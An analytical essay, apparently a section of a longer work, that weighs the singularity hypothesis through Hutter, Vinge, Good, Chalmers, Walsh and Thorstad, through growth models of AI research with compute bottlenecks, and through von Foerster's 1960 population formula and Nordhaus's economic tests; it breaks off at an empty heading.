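How much anyone could see would also depend on whether they were part of the change or watching from outside. Hutter imagines a society of software minds running on computers that keep getting faster. He calls its members insiders and uses "outsiders" for ordinary biological people, who watch at their usual speed.

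At first, outsiders could record what happened inside and play it back slowly, falling steadily further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as one measures the temperature of a gas. Hutter also argues from information theory that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone without the key. He doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

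That describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever better computers. In an outward explosion, the software society turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would certainly notice, because they would be competing with it for the same resources and probably losing.

What insiders notice depends on how they use the extra computing power.

| Use of the extra power | What insiders notice | What outsiders see |
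|---|---|---|
| Speeding up minds and their surroundings equally | Nothing, unless they look outside, where everything slows down | Activity that becomes too fast to follow |
| Speeding up minds only | Slower surroundings, with more time to think about each observation | Better decisions in the same time |
| Adding more minds | No change in their own thinking | A society that may invent faster, and may or may not be smarter as a whole |

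The case of equal speed-up has an odd consequence if growth is hyperbolic. Suppose the simulation runs at 1/(1 − 0.1t) times its starting speed, where t is the number of years that have passed outside. The time that insiders have lived through is then

−10 ln(1 − 0.1t) years

After 9 years outside, they have lived 23 years. After 9.9 years they have lived 46, and after 9.99, 69. Outsiders see their speed approach infinity as year 10 nears, but the insiders experience time at an ordinary pace and have an endless future before year 10, so they never reach it.

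Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, because outsiders would lose track of it and insiders would feel that life was going on normally. He calls his scenarios caricatures, and the conclusion holds only for their late stages. Before losing track, outsiders would see thinking speed up and perhaps become more intelligent. Insiders who could see the outside world could compare clocks and learn that they had become faster. The comparison would not show whether they had also become more intelligent, which depends on what intelligence is.

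Vinge accepted part of this in the 1998 debate. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly call the event a horizon, since a horizon moves ahead of the traveller. Michael Lorrey went further and argued that the singularity would always lie in the future, because people who grow more capable can also imagine more. Vinge still preferred the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same people carry on through the change, which he doubted. He wrote that a child contains everything the embryo was, but that it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had seen past its horizon.

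### Why the present always looks critical

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks we could identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, "things will always look impossibly steep in front of you" and flat behind.

He is right, and Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" fails for this reason too. Even a vivid feeling that everything is about to change is not evidence that this year differs from any other. Sam Altman's statement that we have already passed the event horizon has the same problem. Even in physics, a traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the horizon.

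Seth's argument applies only to pure exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so someone with good enough data could use it to tell an early point from a late one. A pure exponential has no special point, even when someone looks back on it a century later. To date a singularity, even afterwards, historians would need a break in the record, such as a jump in the growth rate or a sudden failure of forecasts that used to work.

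### What would count as evidence

People can write forecasts down in advance and score them later. A forecasting group could ask the same kinds of questions every year about prices, elections or new medical treatments, and record how often its one-year forecasts came true. If Vinge was right, accuracy should fall as superhuman minds take over decisions in those fields. Long-range forecasts are no use for this test because they have always been poor.

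A fall in forecast accuracy would not be enough to show a singularity, since wars and epidemics also ruin forecasts. Comparing people working alone with people assisted by the most capable machines could help separate the causes. If a war has made the world chaotic, both groups should do badly. If the assisted forecasts stay accurate while the unaided ones fail, and no one can understand the machines' reasoning, then the limit lies in human minds, as Vinge supposed. The strong claim is harder to test, because one reliable forecast about the world after the event would refute it, but no number of failures could prove it. Vinge seems to have seen this difficulty, since his 1998 list of possible outcomes put a singularity that is "not recognizable" in the same category as one that never happens.

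The Industrial Revolution would count as a singularity under the weak claim alone. In 1798, with industrialisation already under way in Britain, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep pressing against the food supply. He did not foresee the long rise in living standards that followed. Nor could he foresee a railway network, though he could have understood one if an engineer had explained it to him. Vinge ruled this case out in 2010, writing that the singularity would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture because afterwards "the intelligence of the top players" would be beyond us.

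In *Signs of the singularity*, Vinge (2008, quoted in Gizmodo) described the rise of humans among the animals as the most recent event comparable in scale to the singularity. Two years later he thought the Cambrian explosion, when many complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match. We can learn little about prediction from either precedent, because animals made no forecasts that could have failed.

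Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, argued that the singularity had already happened, because language, money, writing and law let people form organisations that do things no individual can grasp. He had heard, for example, that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had made a similar claim, dating the singularity to centuries ago. They are right if "beyond us" means beyond any single person's understanding. But Vinge's claim is interesting only if it means beyond the understanding of all of us together. The 747 doesn't meet that standard, since for every part there is somebody who can explain how it works.

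## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Vinge's limit on prediction depends on the arrival of minds far greater than ours. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, is one way such minds could arise.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks in 1962 and 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) devotes only three sentences to it. The long paper is mostly about how brains and machines could represent meaning.

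Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often drop this condition when they quote him, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* gives the sentence in full. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

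By Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it must also surpass them at designing machines. If people designed it, it can therefore design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. But this shows only that each machine is better than the last. Intelligence could go from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never reach 2. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large and come quickly, and Good gives no reason in his three sentences to expect either.

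Good also compared the machine with any one person, but its builders will be a large community with shared tools and decades of earlier results. A machine could be cleverer than any of them and still make slower progress than all of them together, at least until somebody runs many copies of it.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into premises so that opponents can say which one they reject. David Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

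1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The conclusion could therefore be true even if Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were wrong about every date they gave.

Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a ban on research. Chalmers did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it is trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems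 might see that creating successors was not in their interest. He was less sure that governments would intervene. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not block the research, because another country might then develop the technology first.

Chalmers gives two reasons to accept premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

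Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

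Premise 3, the explosion itself, rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

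Chalmers defends the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are sound. Chalmers can answer that the thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, and for enough generations to reach AI++. That makes the thesis easier to believe, but he still has no evidence that it holds for those generations.

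The step from AI+ to AI++ is quick only if the generations are short. Here Chalmers draws on a separate idea, the speed explosion. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AIs running on the newest computers do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. On its own, a speed explosion makes minds faster but not more intelligent.

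### Doing without a definition of intelligence

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property that could explode. Chalmers tries to make the argument work even if they are right. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is an ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G explodes, and Chalmers concludes that H explodes too.

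Under this version, anyone who predicts an explosion must say what will explode. Chalmers thinks the ability to do science is a better candidate than the ability to be happy. However, the link he requires between G and H is too weak to support his conclusion. It would hold even if H rose by only one unit each time G became ten times larger. Exponential growth in G would then produce only slow, steady growth in H.

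In an account of one of his talks at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Chalmers was criticized for refusing to define even "AI". Hutter accepts most of Chalmers's argument but objects that he "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is, and so can't tell us what it would mean for intelligence to explode or what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like.

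Hutter prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version of this definition scores every agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but real agents could approximate it increasingly closely. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit on this scale, which at face value rules out an explosion.

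Games show why a ceiling might or might not matter. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy to learn, and a mind a million times faster could not play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computing, so programs can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score I rises steadily from 0 towards 1 over a fixed period, which is not an explosion. Measured by 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence goes to infinity at the end of the period, although it plays exactly the same moves.

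Chalmers accepts a version of this problem. For any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is another, such as its logarithm, that doesn't. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent. This restriction is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to minds nobody has encountered. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out.

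### The condition for an explosion

Economic models of research get around some of this difficulty by measuring technology instead of intelligence. Let A be the level of AI technology and E the amount of research effort. A common rule for progress is

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 52%. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and constant effort, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29% each time the technology doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

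If AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A, the rule becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth formula with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the first doubling time. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and A never becomes infinite. The table gives the time for each case in units of the first doubling time.

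| Increase in A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| About 1 million-fold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| About 1 billion-fold | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| Infinite | 14.9 | Never | Never |

The two cases differ only slightly in λ and β, and the first few doublings would not show clearly which one we were in.

However, AI progress can be fast even if it fails the condition. If the first doubling took a year, the scenario in the right-hand column would still produce a thousandfold improvement in 14 years, which most people would call a revolution.

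### Overtaking humans or reaching infinity

Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machines overtake humans, from a strong one, which requires growth to infinity in finite time. Even linear growth can bring about the weak singularity. Anyone who reached the strong singularity would already have passed the weak one, but passing the weak one doesn't imply reaching the strong one.

He estimates both in a 2020 model. He uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI, and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence starts at 100 times the machine level. Exponential growth closes the gap in about 10 years. AI then takes over the engineering, and its modelled intelligence becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. If he has misjudged the initial gap by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than five years.

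The 2.2-year figure is much less robust than this suggests. In the notation above, Kendiukhov's basic model assumes that λ − β equals 1. That would be true if, for example, doubling the research effort always doubled progress and ideas never got harder to find. With λ − β = 0.1 and the same growth rate at the moment AI takes over, the model would reach infinity about 22 years after human level. If β were larger than λ, only the weak singularity would happen.

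A literal infinity is physically impossible because any computer has limited matter and energy. Chalmers therefore claims only that an explosion could push intelligence and speed to the limits of what physics allows, and that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. The strong singularity then becomes a finite period of accelerating growth that ends far above the human level. In the left-hand column of the table, for example, growth could stop at a thousandfold improvement, halfway through the time it would take to reach the supposed infinity, and still leave people far behind.

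The claim now depends on how high the limit on intelligence is. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that it could be low. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepted the weak singularity because he expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He denied that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Besides the laws of physics, he thought intelligence might face limits of the kind that emerge in complex systems. For example, human social groups seem to be limited to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He admitted that we have no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but he saw no more reason to think the limit is far above us.

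Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution, having only recently produced human intelligence, had already come close to the maximum. Chess and Go support his view, because programs went well past the best human players instead of levelling off near them. These are only two narrow fields, but we can measure both human and program ability in them.

Walsh also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems need. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer twice as powerful can handle only one more item. There are also problems that no computer can solve in general, however fast it runs. These limits are real, but people face them too and still design computers without solving such problems perfectly. Walsh accepts that AI relies on approximate methods but says that these also have limits. His argument shows that a superhuman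 mind could not do everything, but it doesn't show that such a mind couldn't improve AI.

Thorstad bases his version of the argument on physical resources. Today's best transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new chip factories cost billions. He expects growth to slow while engineers look for ways around each limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than today's largest computers need. Better software could also improve AI without smaller transistors. Still, mines, factories and power stations take time to build. Physical constraints are a more convincing reason to expect a slow explosion than one that stops near the human level.

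### Could an explosion start?

Three of Walsh's arguments concern the start of an explosion. One of them, the "fast thinking dog" argument, is that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Speed alone does not produce intelligence, and human intelligence also takes years of experience to develop. This is a good objection to anyone who expects faster hardware alone to start an explosion. It is much weaker once machines can do research, because a mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would produce more mathematics. The benefit would be smaller in fields where experiments take months.

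Walsh then asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Human ability is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and science has repeatedly shown that people are less special than they thought. The usual answer is that humans are special because they can design new intelligence. Walsh finds this circular because it assumes that they are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion.

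The explosion argument doesn't need human intelligence to be special, though. AI research currently depends on human researchers, so the important point is when machines can do their work. Kendiukhov notes that this could happen while AI is still less intelligent than people overall, if it is particularly good at AI development. Walsh is right that nobody has shown that machines at this level could keep improving AI by themselves, but whether they could depends on λ and β.

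Walsh considers one of the strongest objections to be that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, a distinction he discusses under the name meta-intelligence. Chalmers had written that if people create AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh replies that progress in these algorithms has been slow and difficult. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but human researchers, not the speech recognition systems, improved deep learning. He adds that people find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

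This was a fair description of AI in 2016. But designing a learning algorithm is also a task, and a system that can write code and run experiments can work on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses the productivity gains researchers already get from automating AI research, which are still too small for an explosion. The comparison with people is also less worrying than it seems, because engineers routinely change how software learns and compare the result with an unmodified copy, which nobody can do with a human brain.

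### Could it continue?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He questions the growth that is supposed to follow, which would have to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

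That is a fair demand for Bostrom's timetable, but it is less clear that the basic mechanism is extraordinary. If AI does the research, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, which is not an unusual condition. Thorstad's point is stronger when applied to the length of the explosion, since λ has to stay above β while technology improves a thousandfold or more, and we can't tell from today's data whether it will.

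Walsh and Thorstad both expect diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each generation's improvement is half the size of the last, a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence. This limit depends on his assumption that the gains halve. Gains of one half, one third, one quarter and so on also shrink every time, but their sum eventually exceeds any limit. Whether diminishing returns cap intelligence therefore depends on how fast they diminish. Walsh adds that the problems may become harder faster than AI improves or, in other words, that β may be large.

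Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines won't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever works on it. His main example from computing is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by using far more labour and money.

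But this example can also support the case for an explosion. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. An eighteenfold increase in effective research sustained that growth, which makes β about a fifth of λ in the notation above. If transistors had done the research, and research effort had risen in proportion to their number, growth would have exploded.

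Thorstad argues against that last step. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and models of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows much faster than exponentially.

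Part of this comes from the choice of scale. In chess and Go, Thorstad measures performance by Elo rating. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. More importantly, extra computing power can increase research effort without making each researcher more intelligent, by running more copies of a system or running them faster. A million copies of a competent researcher could do an enormous amount of work even if none was a genius, though some of it would be duplicated. This answers the claim that research effort can't keep up with computing power, but it does little to support Good's picture of minds that become steadily cleverer.

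Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting improvement to stay easy once it begins. One is that engineers could train a system on the whole Library of Congress instead of a small database. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. He is right, because training on the same library again would not repeat the first gain.

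His remaining argument is about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would still be very large, and the remaining part may shrink. If people later had to do only one-hundredth of the work, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. So a bottleneck prevents an explosion only if it shrinks too slowly, and researchers have tried to work out how slowly it would have to shrink to do so.

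### Explosions from software alone

Researchers have used the most detailed recent models to study whether better software could cause an intelligence explosion if the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. Hutter thought this implausible in 2012. Such an explosion would not have to wait for new factories, so one of the main reasons to expect a slow process would no longer apply.

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a fixed supply of chips could be the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer depends on σ, a measure of how easily additional thinking can replace computing in research. In the table, γ is the weight of computing among the inputs to research.

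| How well thinking replaces computing | Condition for an explosion | Result if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ < 1) | β < 0 | No explosion |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β | Explosion only if γ is below one-sixth |
| Well (σ > 1) | λ > β | Explosion |

When thinking is a poor replacement for experiments (low σ), extra AI researchers wait for experiments to finish, and total research effort stops growing. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion without AI. σ is therefore at least as important as λ and β.

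*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines how tasks that only people can do limit research. Better technology can make the same AI cheaper to run, or it can let AI do more of these tasks. Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates, the rate at which effective computing power rises and the rate at which the remaining human tasks stop holding research back. Running more copies of an AI that can't do those tasks is therefore not enough for an explosion, which requires λ times the slower rate to exceed β. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology adds 1% to effective computing power but eases the human constraint by only 0.5%. With λ = 0.6, the product is 0.3, which is less than a β of 0.5, so there is no explosion even though λ is larger than β.

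Evidence on these quantities is limited. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, but cautions that this conclusion relies on little data and simplified models. The evidence on computing is mixed. The available data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large systems, a fixed supply of chips could test more and more ideas as software becomes more efficient, but if researchers have to train at full scale to find out, most of those ideas will have to wait for computing power.

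## The singularity as explosive growth of population and output

An explosion in AI research would change most people's lives only if it also changed what the economy can produce. Many economists therefore define the singularity by growth, which statisticians already measure, rather than by intelligence. The best-known early forecast of this kind concerned world population.

### The population formula of 1960

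Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, suggested that the opposite might be true of humans. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, let the growth rate rise with the population N:

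dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite in the year t₀. They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with a typical error of about 7%, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Since k is almost exactly 1, this is hyperbolic growth with p close to 2. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026.

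In 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion, slightly below the actual population. The formula stayed fairly close for about four decades and then failed completely.

| Year | Population in the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
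| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.2 | 99% |

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1970s, about two decades before the population did. Growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, while the formula requires it to keep rising. In the mid-1970s the world had more people than the formula predicted, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) points out that this was still true in 1994. Despite this lag, Alexander (2019), in *1960*, can reasonably trace the failure to the slowdown that began in the 1960s.

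The fit failed because parents in one region after another had fewer children as child mortality fell, incomes and schooling rose, and contraception spread. New technology continued to raise output, but more of the gain went to higher incomes and less to population growth.

The exact date, a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, was partly a joke. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni account of his laboratory, calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day had no significance. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

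They were more serious about birth control. They argued that technology had always kept up with the demand for food, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted governments to find a way to hold families to just over two children. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Two weeks later, Science News left that condition out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

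### Why growth sped up

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the hyperbolic pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology supported more people instead of making them richer. These assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the 1960 formula with k equal to 1.

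Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, and on regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. If larger populations have more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order of size. The regional comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the mechanism, but it covers only four or five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

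Kremer's account also explains why the explosive growth stopped. Once richer families choose to have fewer children, extra output no longer produces extra inventors. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the link, because extra output could buy more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further without any growth in the human population.

In a 2000 paper, Hanson instead described the same history as a series of exponential modes, each with its own steady growth rate. The human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The jump to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the jump to industry made it about 60 times faster again. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Nothing becomes infinite in this version, but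 two earlier jumps are very little evidence of how large a third would be or whether it will happen.

Population figures for the distant past are too rough to show which description is right. Ben Garfinkel made this point in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and doubted that the figures show a smooth acceleration at all. The difference between the two descriptions matters for anyone watching for a singularity, because a new mode in Hanson's sense, unlike a hyperbolic explosion, could begin after decades of steady growth.

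### Nordhaus's economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as a boundary that rapid progress in computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth "will accelerate sharply" as improvements cascade through the economy. He made the idea testable by dating the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

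Cheap computing is not enough to cause explosive growth. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but electronic output can't replace food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else, which economists again measure with σ, the elasticity of substitution. When two things are easy to swap (σ above 1) and one gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises, whereas its share falls if the two are hard to swap (σ below 1).

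On the demand side, Nordhaus imagined consumers who buy only information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts. If σ is below 1, spending shifts towards handicrafts and overall growth falls to their slow rate, a problem the economist William Baumol had called the "cost disease". If σ is above 1, spending shifts towards information and overall growth rises towards that sector's rate. The shift can take a very long time. With σ at 1.25 and computer prices falling by 10% a year relative to other goods, computers' share of spending would rise from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade and add only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

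The supply side is more dramatic. Here firms produce everything with labour and information capital, such as computers and software, and the quality of this capital improves at a constant rate h. If σ is below 1, labour remains the limiting input and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is above 1, capital takes over production until labour hardly matters, and the growth rate of output becomes

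g = h + s·Y/K

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y is output and K is the quantity of capital. Because each unit of capital keeps getting better, Y/K itself grows at the rate h. Growth therefore accelerates without any acceleration in innovation. Nordhaus ran an example with fixed labour, h at 10% a year and σ at 1.25, and growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages rose ever faster too, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

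Output in this model follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's appendix, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a finite-time singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches infinite output in finite time. Economic activity generates data that firms use to automate more work, and automation makes it worthwhile to accumulate more capital. Data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but each makes the other more productive, and together they produce an explosion even when extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

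### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to the United States.

| What a singularity predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Their share of spending tended to fall slightly, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
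| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share rose by about 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster relative to wages | They fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| The ratio of capital to output rises rapidly | It fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012; information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% to 4.5% by 1990, then slipped to 3.7% | Positive |
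| Wage growth accelerates | Real pay rose by 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

Even the positive tests implied a distant date. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but called this tentative and invited others to repeat the tests.

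Nordhaus's conclusion about the economy up to 2014 is convincing. His estimate of a century is much weaker, because it extends a straight line to predict the date of an acceleration. He himself called this kind of projection primitive. He was also unsure why capital's share had risen, since part of the increase could come from housing or measurement errors. Hanson replied in *Failed Singularity Model* that Nordhaus had tested only one model among many. The objection is fair, and Hanson's own growth modes illustrate it, because a new mode might not show up in these figures before it begins.

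Another objection is that official statistics miss much of what computers give people, especially free services. Nordhaus estimated that personal use of the internet was worth about $135 billion to Americans in 2015. Leaving it out would have lowered measured productivity growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year since 1995. He also considered whether statisticians understate productivity growth in consumer technology by as much as 10% a year. Since this technology made up about 2.5% of GDP, he put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, about a fifth of the productivity growth he measured. An error of that size would matter, but it is too small to conceal the growth expected in a singularity.

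Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version under the same title. He replaced some of the tests and added one of σ itself, for capital and labour. The estimates were close to 1, and he could not reliably tell whether σ was above or below 1, so the test was inconclusive about the most important parameter in his theory. Of the six supply-side tests in this version, four were negative or ambiguous. Most of the data files released with the article date from 2014 to 2016, several years before ChatGPT.

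### Repeating the tests in 2026

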